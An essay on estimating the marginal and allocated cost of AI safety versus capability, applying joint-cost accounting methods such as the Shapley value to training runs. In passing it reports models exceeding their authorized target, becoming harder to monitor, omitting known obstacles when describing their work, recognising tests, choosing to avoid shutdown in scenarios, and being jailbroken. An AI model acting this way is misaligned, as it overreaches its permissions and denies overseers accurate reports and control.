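Some recent models have improved in both safety and capability. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with 65.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorized target when a task is difficult or impossible, Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra handled unsafe requests more safely and refused fewer harmless ones. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior.

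The same release was also harder to monitor, because Astra's written reasoning was less likely to include incriminating information. Most people would count that as a loss of safety. Safety therefore improved in some respects and worsened in others, and a single marginal cost for it would depend on how much weight the developer gave to each component.

The comparison also doesn't show what any of the improvements cost. OpenAI's changes to improve alignment, or how well the model behaves as intended, ranged from the mix of pretraining data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning. Other changes made the model more capable. The two releases show that a developer can improve capability and alignment together, but so much changed between them that nobody outside the company can tell which change produced which result.

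Suppose a developer does isolate one change and finds that another $1 million of general training adds 4 points of capability and 2 of safety. If the developer knows no other way to change the scores, safety and capability come in fixed proportions over this range, like a steer's meat and hide, so neither score has a marginal cost of its own.

The position changes if there is a second kind of training that moves the scores in a different ratio. Suppose $1 million of safety training adds 12 points of safety but costs the model 1 point of capability. The developer can then spend $4 million on safety training and $1 million on general training:

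- Capability: −4 + 4 = 0 points
- Safety: 48 + 2 = 50 points

The $5 million buys 50 points of safety and leaves capability unchanged, so the marginal cost of safety is $100,000 a point, as in the formula for the $100 million run. Properties that usually rise together can therefore have separate marginal costs, as long as the developer has more than one way to change them.

### Properties that trade off

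In the last example, safety training appears to cost about $83,000 a point, because $1 million buys 12 points. The true marginal cost is $100,000, because the developer also has to win back the lost capability. Researchers call that loss the alignment tax or safety tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a difference between two scores of one model:

Alignment tax = general score before safety training − general score after it

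The definition expresses the loss in points, and converting it into dollars requires finding the cheapest way to restore those points.

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured a large loss of this kind. They further trained s1.1-32B, a model that other researchers had trained to reason at length, on 1,000 examples of harmful questions. In one version, the examples showed a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal, and in the other, called SafeChain, they showed long reasoning. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics and science tests, and the share of 1,000 harmful questions that the model answered harmfully.

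| Stage | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then direct-refusal training | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Or SafeChain training | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training made the model more capable and much more harmful, and each kind of safety training partly or wholly reversed both changes. For every point of harm removed, training on direct refusals lowered reasoning by about half a point, and training on SafeChain lowered reasoning by about a quarter of a point.

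The safety training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight Nvidia H200 chips, which comes to at most $8 even at $4 per chip-hour. But direct-refusal training removed more accuracy than reasoning training had added. For a developer who needed that accuracy, the expense of recovering it would make up nearly all of the marginal cost, and a log of the safety training's chip-hours would leave it out.

Results varied between models. When Huang and colleagues used SafeChain on a reasoning model from DeepSeek, its accuracy on the science test GPQA fell by only 1 point, from 55.6 to 54.6 percent, while harmful answers fell from 50.7 to 42.1 percent. On a third model, LIMO, accuracy fell by 8 points and harmful answers rose slightly.

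Huang and colleagues thought the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. They suggested that DeepSeek's model lost so little because a related model had written the SafeChain examples, so their style was familiar. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) later supported this idea, tracing part of the tax to training a model on text it did not write. Such training changes how the model produces the entire response, including the general reasoning, even though only a few passages determine whether the answer is safe. The paper proposes having the model learn from its own responses and concentrating the changes on those passages.

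*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) also confines training to the pieces of text that matter for safety. It needed only 100 harmful examples, less than 1 percent of the data earlier methods used, and reports strong results on seven safety benchmarks with minimal losses on five capability benchmarks. *SAVeR²* (2026) has the same goal, but selects examples of moderate difficulty and rewards answers that a program can check.

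These methods matter for the cost of safety because economists define marginal cost by the cheapest known method. If a packer ruins half the meat while removing the hide, the loss reflects poor technique rather than the marginal cost of hides. Huang and colleagues' 31-point loss is therefore better evidence about one crude technique than about safety, and a developer who calculated a marginal cost from it in 2025 would have had to lower the figure in 2026. However, the newer results do not establish that the alignment tax is zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, points out that studies of the tax measure different things, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

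### Properties that move independently

The marginal cost of safety is easiest to find when a change improves safety and leaves capability alone. The developer doesn't have to spend anything to restore capability, so the marginal cost is the cost of the change.

Filtering the pretraining text comes close to varying safety separately from capability. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. To try to keep some of them from learning facts that could help someone make a biological weapon, the team used a program to search every document for suspicious terms and a small classifier to check those that contained at least two. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed everything the search had flagged, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. They replaced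 what they removed with other text, so all the models trained on the same amount.

The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics, and the gap persisted when O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach them the missing facts with 300 million tokens of relevant text. The team observed no loss of unrelated capabilities, but this kind of safety consists of removing a capability. They left virology and medical genomics out of their tests of general knowledge because these subjects overlapped too much with the dangerous material. A vaccine researcher might reasonably say that the filter made the model less capable.

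The classifier used 0.83 percent as many operations as training did, but filtering's share is larger when measured in chip-hours. The filtering run occupied 80 H100 chips for about a day and a half, or roughly 2,900 chip-hours. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) put training a model of the same size on the same amount of text at about 20,000 chip-hours. Filtering therefore used about 14 percent as many chip-hours as training, although the chips may have been idle for part of the time, since the search for terms runs on ordinary processors. Either share would be smaller for a larger model, because the operations needed for training grow in proportion to the number of weights, while a filter reads each document once whatever the size of the model.

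Unlike O'Brien and colleagues, who removed text from the training data, Tice and colleagues added documents they had generated, such as news articles and stories, in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice and acts as its developers would want. These made up about 1 percent of the training text. The team then gave the models thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. A model trained without the documents chose the misaligned action, such as avoiding shutdown, 45 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for a model trained with them. On questions for which the team had generated no documents, the rate fell from 40 to 6 percent.

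At $2 per chip-hour, the 20,000 hours cost $40,000, so training on an extra 1 percent of text cost about $400. Writing the documents with other AI models probably cost more, since generating 5.5 billion tokens would cost $550 even at 10 cents per million. The average score on seven capability benchmarks also fell by 2 to 4 percentage points, depending on when the team introduced the text. In the worst case, the score on a test of physical common sense dropped from 66 to 55 percent, while the score on a test of following instructions stayed at 62 percent.

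It is unclear whether this loss is a trade-off. Two runs that differ only in the random order of their training text can produce slightly different scores, and Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat their runs to measure this variation. The marginal cost of the improvement was about $1,000 if the loss is noise, but if the loss is real, the developer must also pay to regain up to 4 points, which could cost far more.

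Later stages of training can also change the effect of earlier ones. When Tice and colleagues added training documents about AI systems behaving badly, the share of misaligned choices rose from 45 to 51 percent. But after all the models went through the same later training, the one trained on these documents was less misaligned than the one trained without them. A developer who measured the documents' effect before the later training would have got its direction wrong.

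Refusals seem particularly easy to vary alone. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026, using variants built on one underlying version of the model. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant without OpenAI's separate biological classifiers rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. SecureBio reported this on October 30, and OpenAI supplied updated versions on November 6. The updated variant refused every such request. A week's work puts a fairly low ceiling on the cost of that one behavior, relative to the cost of training the model. This is weak evidence about the rest of safety, since *EvalSafetyGap* warns against concluding from localized refusal behavior that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end.

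Capability can also rise while measured safety stays about the same. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents GPT-6.2 Astra as a better model for demanding work. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI reported that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. The company also found that the model had become less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, and in response adjusted when it refuses high-risk requests.

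Equal safety scores don't show that the extra capability had no effect on safety. OpenAI may have needed a good deal of safety work to keep the scores level, as it did with the jailbreaks, and the cost of that work would then be part of the marginal cost of capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argues that equal scores don't mean equal safety. He expects alignment tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow as models improve, so he takes similar scores to mean that developers are losing ground. OpenAI found that the new model showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, which gives his argument some support.

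### Measuring marginal cost on a large run

To measure the marginal cost of safety in the $100 million run, a developer would need a second run that differed in only one respect. Repeating the whole run would double the cost, and a single repetition would not show how much of the difference between the runs was due to chance.

Small models are a cheaper substitute, but their results may not carry over to larger ones. The models that Tice and colleagues trained were far behind the best of their time, and answered simple two-choice questions instead of carrying out long tasks. No one yet knows how the effect of such text changes with model size.

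The developer could also branch the large run near its end. Tice and colleagues tried adding their text only in a short final stage, using a tenth as much of it. After later training, that model chose the misaligned action 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for a model that had received the text throughout. If the same holds at a larger scale, a developer could save the weights after spending $98 million, then finish the run twice, with and without the safety text, for an extra $2 million. Like the earlier branch into release and test versions, this would measure the cost of the late safety training but would not divide the shared $98 million between safety and capability.

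## The Shapley value as an answer to Thomas

Experiments can show what each purpose adds to the cost of a training run, but they leave most of the $100 million undivided. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, divides all of it. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley derived it in 1953 to measure what a player could expect from taking part in a cooperative game, given what every possible group of players could obtain together. It is the amount the player adds on joining, averaged over all the orders in which the players could join. When people share a cost, the rule charges each of them the average amount by which their joining raises the bill.

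Callen applied this rule to the bakery's oven and van, and concluded that Thomas "paints too gloomy a picture."

### Two participants and three

With two participants there are only two orders, so the charge is a simple average:

Charge to the oven = ½ × (oven alone) + ½ × (both together − van alone)

In the first year, the oven's two possible charges, $178 and $173, average $175.50. The van's, $54 and $49, average $51.50, and the two averages add up to the $227 charge for the pair. Over three years, the oven's share of the $1,484 purchase price is $992 and the van's is $492, so each gets half of the $16 the bakery saved by buying both.

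Callen thought the accountant could equally well divide the cash first and work out the depreciation from that. The two methods give close but not identical results. Splitting the extra $78 of first-year cash equally and then calculating each project's rate of return gives charges of about $174.90 and $52.50.

*Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development* (Young, Okada and Hashimoto, 1982) illustrates the rule with three invented towns that need new water supplies. Building separately, the large town would pay $6.5 million, the medium one $4.2 million and the small one $1.5 million. The large and medium towns could build together for $10.3 million, and the medium and small towns for $5.3 million. The large and small towns are too far apart to save anything as a pair. One system for all three would cost $10.6 million, which is $1.6 million less than three separate ones. The table shows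 how much each town adds to the cost, in millions of dollars.

| Order of joining | Large town | Medium town | Small town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, medium, small | 6.5 | 3.8 | 0.3 |
| Large, small, medium | 6.5 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Medium, large, small | 6.1 | 4.2 | 0.3 |
| Medium, small, large | 5.3 | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| Small, large, medium | 6.5 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Small, medium, large | 5.3 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
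| Average (Shapley value) | 6.03 | 3.53 | 1.03 |

Each town comes first in two of the six orders, last in two, and second after each of its neighbours in one. The formula weights the amounts accordingly:

Charge = ⅓ × (cost alone) + ⅙ × (amount added to one neighbour) + ⅙ × (amount added to the other neighbour) + ⅓ × (amount added to both)

The medium town saves $0.67 million compared with building alone, and the others save $0.47 million each. It does better because neither of the others can save anything without it.

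### From game theory to accounting

The economist Martin Shubik brought the rule into accounting in *Incentives, Decentralized Control, the Assignment of Joint Costs and Internal Pricing* (1962). Shubik wanted managers' rewards to match the worth of their decisions to the firm, and examined the problems of control that arise when a firm assigns joint costs by convention. The proposal was to treat the divisions of a firm as players and to read Shapley's axioms, the basic requirements from which he derived the rule, as accounting conventions. Gary Biddle and Richard Steinberg summarize these conventions as five properties in their chapter of *Cost Allocation* (Young, 1985), a collection of papers:

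- A division's share of the profit depends only on what each possible combination of divisions could earn.
- Divisions that contribute alike get equal shares, whatever their names.
- The shares add up to the total.
- A division that adds nothing to any combination gets nothing.
- If an accountant merges two allocation problems into one, each division gets the sum of its two shares.

Only the Shapley value has all five properties. The last, additivity, is convenient for accountants because they can divide wages and interest separately without worrying about which category a cost belongs in.

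The rule works well for airport runways, whose cost depends on the largest aircraft that uses them. Young's chapter gives figures for Birmingham airport in England in 1968 and 1969. The Shapley value divides the cost of a runway for the smallest aircraft equally among all 13,572 landings. It then divides the extra cost of each larger runway equally among only the landings of aircraft that need it. The charge for landing a Boeing 707, the most demanding type, would be about 33 times the charge for a Fokker Friendship, the least demanding.

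Biddle and Steinberg found few other uses. They thought the Shapley value suits common costs better than joint costs, because Shapley assumed that the participants are decision-makers who can judge their own prospects, which is true of a division's manager but not of an oven. They gave Callen's use of the rule for investment projects as a departure from this assumption. The objection is not decisive, because an accountant can accept the five properties as reasonable without assuming that the participants make decisions.

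### Callen's three axioms

Thomas required an accountant to defend a method against every alternative. Callen tried to meet this demand with three axioms from the economist Jan Mossin:

- If a project does not interact with the rest of the firm, its depreciation depends only on its own costs and revenue.
- If two projects do not interact with each other, the depreciation for the pair is the sum of their separate depreciation, even if each interacts with the firm.
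- Projects with the same costs and revenue get the same depreciation.

According to Callen, anyone who accepts all three conditions must use the Shapley value, because no other method satisfies them. That would give the accountant a reason to choose $175.50 from the range of $173 to $178.

Shapley's original axioms are similar, and the bakery example shows how they lead to a single answer. The accountant can break the $227 into three parts: $178 for the oven alone, $54 for the van alone, and minus $5 that arises only when the bakery has both. The oven bears the $178 and the van bears the $54, since neither amount depends on the other project. The minus $5 would disappear if the bakery gave up either project, so equal treatment assigns minus $2.50 to each. Additivity then lets the accountant add up each project's shares, which gives $175.50 for the oven and $51.50 for the van.

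A critic could object to the equal split because the oven costs twice as much as the van. Biddle and Steinberg describe a rival method by the accounting researcher Shane Moriarity, which divides the saving in proportion to what each participant would pay alone. It would charge the oven $174.16 and the van $52.84. Gangolly (1981), in *On Joint Cost Allocation*, extended this approach to cases where some participants could form a smaller group. Proportional sharing violates additivity, but a manager who cares more about proportion has no reason to abandon it.

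Callen acknowledged that the argument depends on the accounting profession accepting the axioms, and that without a uniquely justifiable method Thomas was probably right. But even if the whole profession accepted them, that would answer only Thomas's charge that the $175.50 is arbitrary. The figure would still be incorrigible in his sense, because no fact about the oven favours it over $174.16. Callen could call it corrigible only by using the word to mean that no other allocation satisfies reasonable criteria.

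### Choosing among axioms

The main reply to Callen is that accountants who argued about formulas will argue about axioms instead. This might still be progress, since managers may find it easier to agree on axioms than on an allocation scheme, a suggestion Biddle and Steinberg mention.

More than one set of axioms also supports the Shapley value. Young showed that it is the only symmetric method under which a division never pays more when it adds less to every group's costs. *Producer Incentives in Cost Allocation* (Young 1985) proves a similar result for a version of the rule that sets a unit cost for each of several goods. Billera and Heath (1982), in *Allocation of Shared Costs*, found that only one procedure for estimating unit costs has four properties they considered desirable. Callen's case is stronger because different starting points can lead to the same family of methods.

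Other axioms support other methods. To find the nucleolus, an accountant works out how much better off each possible group of participants is inside a project than outside it, and chooses the division that makes the smallest of these gains as large as possible. Like the Shapley value, the nucleolus is the only method that satisfies a certain set of axioms. The most important of these is consistency, which requires that if some participants take the others' charges as given and divide what remains by the same method, their own charges stay the same. An accountant who finds consistency more compelling than additivity can therefore defend the nucleolus just as Callen defended the Shapley value.

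#### Seven ways to share a water bill

Young and colleagues showed how much the choice can matter in a real project. Eighteen municipalities in the Skåne region of southern Sweden needed more water by 1980. Estimating the cost of every possible combination would have required 262,143 calculations, so the team grouped the municipalities into six districts. Building separately would have cost the districts 108.61 million Swedish kronor, compared with 83.82 million for one shared system.

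The study compared seven methods. One divides the cost by population and another by water demand. The separable costs-remaining benefits method, which American planners used for dams, charges each participant the cost it adds when it joins last, then divides the remaining cost in proportion to what each would still save. The other four are the Shapley value, the nucleolus and two of its variants. The weak nucleolus measures a group's gain per member, and the proportional nucleolus measures it relative to what the group could save without the others. The charges are in millions of kronor.

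| Method | Ängelholm | Helsingborg | Kävlinge | Lund | Malmö | Trelleborg | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each district alone | 21.95 | 17.08 | 10.91 | 15.88 | 20.81 | 21.98 | |
| Population | 10.13 | 21.00 | 3.19 | 8.22 | 34.22 | 7.07 | Two districts pay more than they would alone |
| Demand | 13.07 | 16.01 | 7.30 | 6.87 | 28.48 | 12.08 | One district pays more than it would alone |
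| Separable costs-remaining benefits | 19.54 | 13.28 | 5.62 | 10.90 | 16.66 | 17.82 | Three districts would do better by leaving together; a charge can fall when the total rises |
| Shapley value | 20.01 | 10.71 | 6.61 | 10.37 | 16.94 | 19.18 | Three districts would do better by leaving together |
| Nucleolus | 20.35 | 12.06 | 5.00 | 8.61 | 18.32 | 19.49 | A charge can fall when the total rises |
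| Weak nucleolus | 20.03 | 12.52 | 3.94 | 9.07 | 18.54 | 19.71 | Can reward a participant that brings no savings |
| Proportional nucleolus | 20.36 | 12.46 | 3.52 | 8.67 | 18.82 | 19.99 | None of the above |

Helsingborg, Kävlinge and Lund are the three districts that would do better by leaving. They could supply themselves for 27.26 million kronor, but they would pay 27.69 million under the Shapley value and 29.80 million under the dam planners' method.

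To test the effect of a cost overrun, Young and colleagues added 4 million kronor to the project's total cost. Kävlinge's charge fell from 5.00 to 4.51 million under the nucleolus, and from 5.62 to 5.46 million under the dam planners' method. The Shapley value divided the extra cost equally among the six districts, so Kävlinge, with 26,800 people, would have paid as much of it as Malmö, with 287,300. The team doubted that this was fair.

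They concluded that no method is best in all circumstances, though they liked the proportional nucleolus. IIASA's *Sharing Costs Fairly* (1981), a plain-language account from the research institute that hosted the study, said more bluntly that a correct answer to cost allocation "does not exist." The Swedish planners divided the cost by population because they lacked the information that more elaborate methods need. The population figures were hard to dispute, but this method would charge Malmö's district 13.41 million kronor more than it would pay alone.

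The ranking of methods also changed with the axioms, although the Swedish costs stayed the same. In 1982 Young and colleagues wrote that the nucleolus might not be a reasonable method, because a participant's charge can fall when the total cost rises. By 1985 Young considered the Shapley value and the nucleolus the most satisfactory methods. The case for the nucleolus was now based on consistency, which the earlier comparison had not included.

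Nor can an accountant simply insist on every attractive axiom at once. Young proved that with five or more participants, no method can always satisfy both of these requirements:

- Whenever possible, no group pays more than it would by leaving.
- If one group becomes more expensive to serve and nothing else changes, none of its members pays less.

This is a precise example of the kind of conflict that Thomas reported in 1982 among the goals for joint-cost allocation. Some methods are still better than others, since the proportional nucleolus avoids faults that the dam planners' method has. But because of the conflict, the best method depends on which goal people are willing to give up, and Callen's axioms do not settle that.

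### What "safety alone" means

With only two participants, the Shapley value, the nucleolus and the dam planners' method all split the saving equally, so the choice of axioms matters less for a run with two purposes than it did for six Swedish districts. A larger difficulty is that, before anyone chooses a formula, an accountant must decide who the participants are and what each of them could do alone. In *The Cooperative Form, the Value and the Allocation of Joint Costs*, Shubik (1984) admitted that he had paid too little attention in 1962 to describing each case properly.

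The Shapley value can divide a cost among purposes by treating each purpose as a participant. In the 1930s the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American public agency, built dams for navigation, flood control and power. Young reproduces figures showing that a system would have cost $163.5 million for navigation alone, $140.8 million for flood control alone and $250.1 million for power alone, while a system for all three cost $412.6 million. Young also gives the cost for each pair of purposes, and on these figures the Shapley value charges $117.8 million to navigation, $100.8 million to flood control and $194.0 million to power. Engineers could estimate these costs because they knew what a dam built for power alone would look like.

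For the $100 million run, capability alone would cost $95 million, because the developer could leave out the $5 million of safety-specific training. Safety's share is then:

Safety's share = ½ × (cost of safety alone) + ½ × ($100 million − $95 million)

The cost of safety alone depends on what "safety alone" means. A developer whose only aim was to avoid harm from its model could train no model, which would cost nothing. It could also train a safe model without the $15 million of capability-specific training, for $85 million. Or it could hold that safety work is meant to make a model of this capability safe, in which case safety alone requires the whole $100 million run.

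| Meaning of "safety alone" | Calculation | Safety's share | Capability's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | ½ × $0 + ½ × $5 million | $2.5 million | $97.5 million |
| A safe model without capability-specific training | ½ × $85 million + ½ × $5 million | $45 million | $55 million |
| An equally capable safe model | ½ × $100 million + ½ × $5 million | $52.5 million | $47.5 million |

The three shares differ by up to $50 million, although the run and its cost are the same in every row. Changing the formula has a much smaller effect. Moriarity's proportional method would charge safety $0, $47.2 million and $51.3 million in the three cases, always within $2.5 million of the Shapley value.

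If pursuing safety alone would mean training no model, the two separate costs add up to $95 million, less than the $100 million joint cost. This violates the usual premise that a joint project costs no more than separate ones. The Shapley formula still produces two shares that add up to $100 million, but each is $2.5 million more than its purpose would cost alone. Young and colleagues justify the premise on the grounds that a joint project can always serve its participants separately if that is cheaper. The developer does not have this option, because it cannot both train a model and not train one.

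They also define the cost of going alone as the least cost of providing the same service. A town could not claim a stand-alone cost of zero on the grounds that its residents could go without water. By that standard, "no model" is a poor interpretation of what safety alone would require, since the run is meant to provide a model that people can use safely.

The $85 million reading easily satisfies the premise, because the separate costs total $180 million, but it less clearly satisfies the definition. A weaker model might be safer than the finished one, because it knows less that could help someone make a weapon, or less safe, because it understands its instructions less well. The developer could find out by training the weaker model, but would not learn whether that model was what people had meant by safety alone.

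The $100 million reading keeps the service the same by defining "safety alone" to include capability. An even-handed accountant might then define "capability alone" to include safety, so that both purposes required the whole run. Each would bear $50 million, and the $95 million figure for capability would no longer affect the split.

An accountant using the Shapley value must also choose how many purposes to count. Young gives the example of a mathematician who flies from Washington to lecture in New York, Boston and Chicago for a fare of $540. Calculated from the fares for shorter trips, the Shapley value is $60 for the New York sponsor, $105 for the Boston sponsor and $375 for the Chicago sponsor. But if the mathematician gives two lectures in New York, three in Boston and one in Chicago, the accountant could treat each lecture as a participant. The sponsors would then pay $52, $123 and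 $365 for the same flights.

The same thing can happen to the training run. Suppose a developer lists "refusing dangerous requests" and "reporting honestly" as separate purposes, with $2 million and $3 million of specific training, and uses the $85 million reading. The $80 million of shared training is now split among three purposes instead of two, so each bears $26.7 million. Safety's total share rises from $45 million to $58.3 million because the developer has divided one heading into two.

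A developer could publish its definitions and apply the Shapley value consistently from one run to the next. Readers could then check the arithmetic and, with enough experiments, the cost of each model in the definitions. But a regulator who took "safety alone" to mean an equally capable safe model would still calculate $52.5 million where the developer reported $45 million, and no one could tell from the compute log which of them was wrong. The Shapley value needs an agreed meaning for pursuing each purpose alone, which a dual-purpose run does not provide.

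## Reporting rules for activities with two purposes

Even if people never agree on what "safety alone" means, a regulator can get consistent figures by writing a rule for how to report dual-purpose costs. The rule may permit a split under stated conditions, or it may be a classification rule, which puts the whole activity in one category. American charities follow a standard that combines the two.

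### A charity's letter

Suppose a cancer charity spends $100,000 on printing and mailing a letter that explains how to check for skin cancer, urges readers to check themselves, and asks for money. The charity must report spending on its programs (the work it exists to do) separately from spending on fundraising, but the same printing and postage serve both purposes. Donors tend to prefer charities with low fundraising costs, so the charity would like to report as much of the $100,000 as possible under programs.

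ASC 958-720, the part of the American accounting standards that covers such letters, lets the charity divide the cost only if the letter passes three tests:

- Purpose: the letter must aim to get readers to do something specific that furthers the charity's mission. Checking their skin counts, but giving money does not. The letter fails if most of anyone's fee for working on it depends on how much it raises.
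- Audience: the charity must have chosen the readers for their need or ability to take that action. If the mailing list includes past donors, or people the charity picked because they were likely to give, the letter fails unless the charity can show that it also had a suitable reason for choosing them.
- Content: the text must call for the action, and must explain why it is needed and how it helps unless that is obvious.

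If the letter fails any one test, the charity must report the whole cost as fundraising. This includes costs that would have counted as education if mailed separately, such as $10,000 for a leaflet about skin cancer in the same envelope.

If the letter passes, the charity charges the leaflet to education and must divide the $100,000 by a rational, systematic and consistent method. The standard's guidance illustrates the physical units method, which charges education $60,000 if 60 of the letter's 100 lines are about skin cancer. It also illustrates a method that divides the cost in proportion to what each purpose would have cost by itself. Separate mailings might have cost $90,000 each, since each would need its own envelopes and stamps, so education would be charged $50,000.

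The standard therefore does not solve Thomas's problem for letters that pass its tests, but it does limit the harm. The tests depend on things an auditor can look up, such as the fundraiser's contract, the mailing list and the text of the letter. The charity must also disclose the total joint cost and how much went to each function, so a reader who distrusts the split can add the amounts back together.

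If a regulator wrote similar tests for training runs, the first and third would carry over fairly well. An auditor could check whether the run included examples of refusing dangerous requests, and whether staff bonuses depended only on capability scores. The audience test has no obvious counterpart. A larger problem is that once a run passed, the developer would need a formula for dividing $100 million between two properties of one model. The part of the charity rule that works for a training run is the default, which needs no formula because it assigns the whole cost to the less flattering category.

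### Avoiding the division

Environmental analysts have a different approach. In a life cycle assessment, an analyst adds up the environmental effects of a product from raw materials to disposal. When one process yields several products, as when a dairy herd yields milk and beef, the analyst has to decide how much of the herd's greenhouse gas belongs to the milk. ISO 14044, the international standard for these assessments, sets an order of preference:

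1. Avoid allocation where possible, either by subdividing the process and collecting separate data for each part, or by widening the system under study to include the additional products.
2. Otherwise, divide the emissions in a way that reflects how they change when the quantity of each product changes.
3. If that isn't possible, use some other relationship, such as the products' prices.

Widening the system lets the analyst compare two farms without splitting either farm's emissions between milk and beef. Suppose farm A produces 1,000 tonnes of milk and 30 tonnes of beef a year and emits 1,500 tonnes of greenhouse gas. Farm B produces the same amount of milk but only 10 tonnes of beef, and emits 1,300 tonnes. To compare them on equal output, the analyst adds the emissions from producing the 20 tonnes of beef that B doesn't supply. If a beef-only herd would emit 20 tonnes of gas for each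 tonne of meat, this adds 400 tonnes and brings B's total to 1,700, which is 200 more than A's.

The analyst still has to judge what would replace the missing beef. If people would eat chicken instead, at 5 tonnes of gas per tonne of meat, B's total would be only 1,400 tonnes and B would be cleaner after all. Making this judgment is better than choosing a formula, because surveys and sales figures can provide evidence about what people would eat.

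An AI developer can use both ways of avoiding allocation. It can subdivide its work by reporting separate costs for the $2 million classifier and any late stage of training that it logs separately, though the cost of the shared training would remain undivided. It can also widen the comparison to include what a rival would have to spend to make its model as safe. Suppose a rival spends $92 million on a model that is just as capable but less safe, and would need another $12 million of training to match the first model on an agreed set of safety tests. The rival's cost for a comparable model is $104 million, against $100 million for the first developer. An investor who accepts the tests could conclude that the first developer is more efficient without knowing what either spent on safety.

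The second preference in ISO 14044 resembles the experiments that measure marginal cost, which do not divide the cost of the shared training. The third preference needs separate prices for safety and capability, which do not exist.

ISO 14044 also requires a sensitivity analysis whenever several allocation procedures seem applicable, so that readers can see how much the choice affects the result. A developer that followed this requirement and published $45 million as safety's share of the run's cost would also have to show that other defensible methods give anything from $5 million to $85 million.

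### What company accounts require

Ordinary company accounting rules don't require a developer to divide the cost of a training run between safety and capability. The chemical plant had to split its joint cost because IAS 2 required it to value unsold stock. A developer has no unsold stock of models to value, because it can serve another customer from the same weights.

American accounting rules generally require a company to record research and development costs as expenses when it incurs them. If the $100 million run is research, it reduces this year's profit by $100 million, whether the developer wanted a safer model, a more capable one, or both. International rules treat certain development costs as an asset once a project meets a list of conditions, and the company then spreads the cost over later years. That would bring back Thomas's original problem of depreciation. But the asset would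 be one model, so the accountant would still divide its cost among years, not between safety and capability.

Investors instead get a breakdown of compute spending in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on October 26. American law requires this document before a public sale of shares. According to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the compute bill for the first half of the year was $8.9 billion. Most of it went to research and development, and the company estimates that less than a third, or under $3 billion, went to serving customers.

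This split is useful to investors because the cost of serving customers rises with sales, while research spending is a bet on future models. It is also much easier than splitting safety from capability, because logs can record which job each chip was doing. Accountants still have to estimate how to classify some chip-hours, such as those of chips kept idle in case demand rises.

Anthropic's investors also have an unusual reason to ask about safety, because the company is a public benefit corporation. It must balance its stockholders' financial interests against both the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public benefit, which Anthropic gives as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, requires such corporations to report to stockholders at least every two years on how they have promoted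 their public benefit, but does not require them to state how much they spent on it.

### Anthropic's 6 percent

In September 2026, a month before the filing, Anthropic published its own measurements of how much of its research AI performs, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. It wanted to let the public see progress inside AI companies while governments and developers considered slowing that progress. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company as saying it included compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Chips can be counted and their use leaves records, but an outsider would find it hard to measure the quality of a researcher's ideas.

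Anthropic estimated that about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development between July 13 and 20 went to safety research. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, lists the main exclusions. The estimate does not count work that advances both capability and safety, or the compute that runs safety classifiers, which is a separate pool. Anthropic described the estimate as conservative because of these exclusions.

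The 6 percent thus results from a classification rule, and the $100 million run would add nothing to it. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of research compute, of which 6 go to work that benefits only safety, 25 to work that benefits both safety and capability, and 69 to work that benefits only capability. The developer can truthfully report either that 6 percent went to safety research or that 31 percent went to work that benefited safety. A reader who sees only the 6 percent might wrongly suppose that the other 94 percent did nothing for safety.

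If the classification was accurate, at least 6 percent of research compute that week went to work with a safety benefit. Nobody outside the company can tell how much more there was without knowing the size of the dual-purpose category.

The period, one week in July, is also short. A developer may do its safety training in a burst near the end of a project that lasts several months. If safety took 4 percent of research compute in each of the first eleven weeks and 28 percent in the twelfth, the average would be 6 percent, but the figure for any single week would be 4 or 28 percent. A reader with only one week's figure couldn't tell whether that week was typical.

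IT之家 also reports Anthropic's warning that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so its share of compute does not represent the overall effort. For example, a team that spends a month reading transcripts of a model's mistakes may use very few chips. If safety researchers made up 20 percent of a company's technical staff and used 6 percent of its research compute, both percentages would be correct, and an outsider interested in effort would want both.

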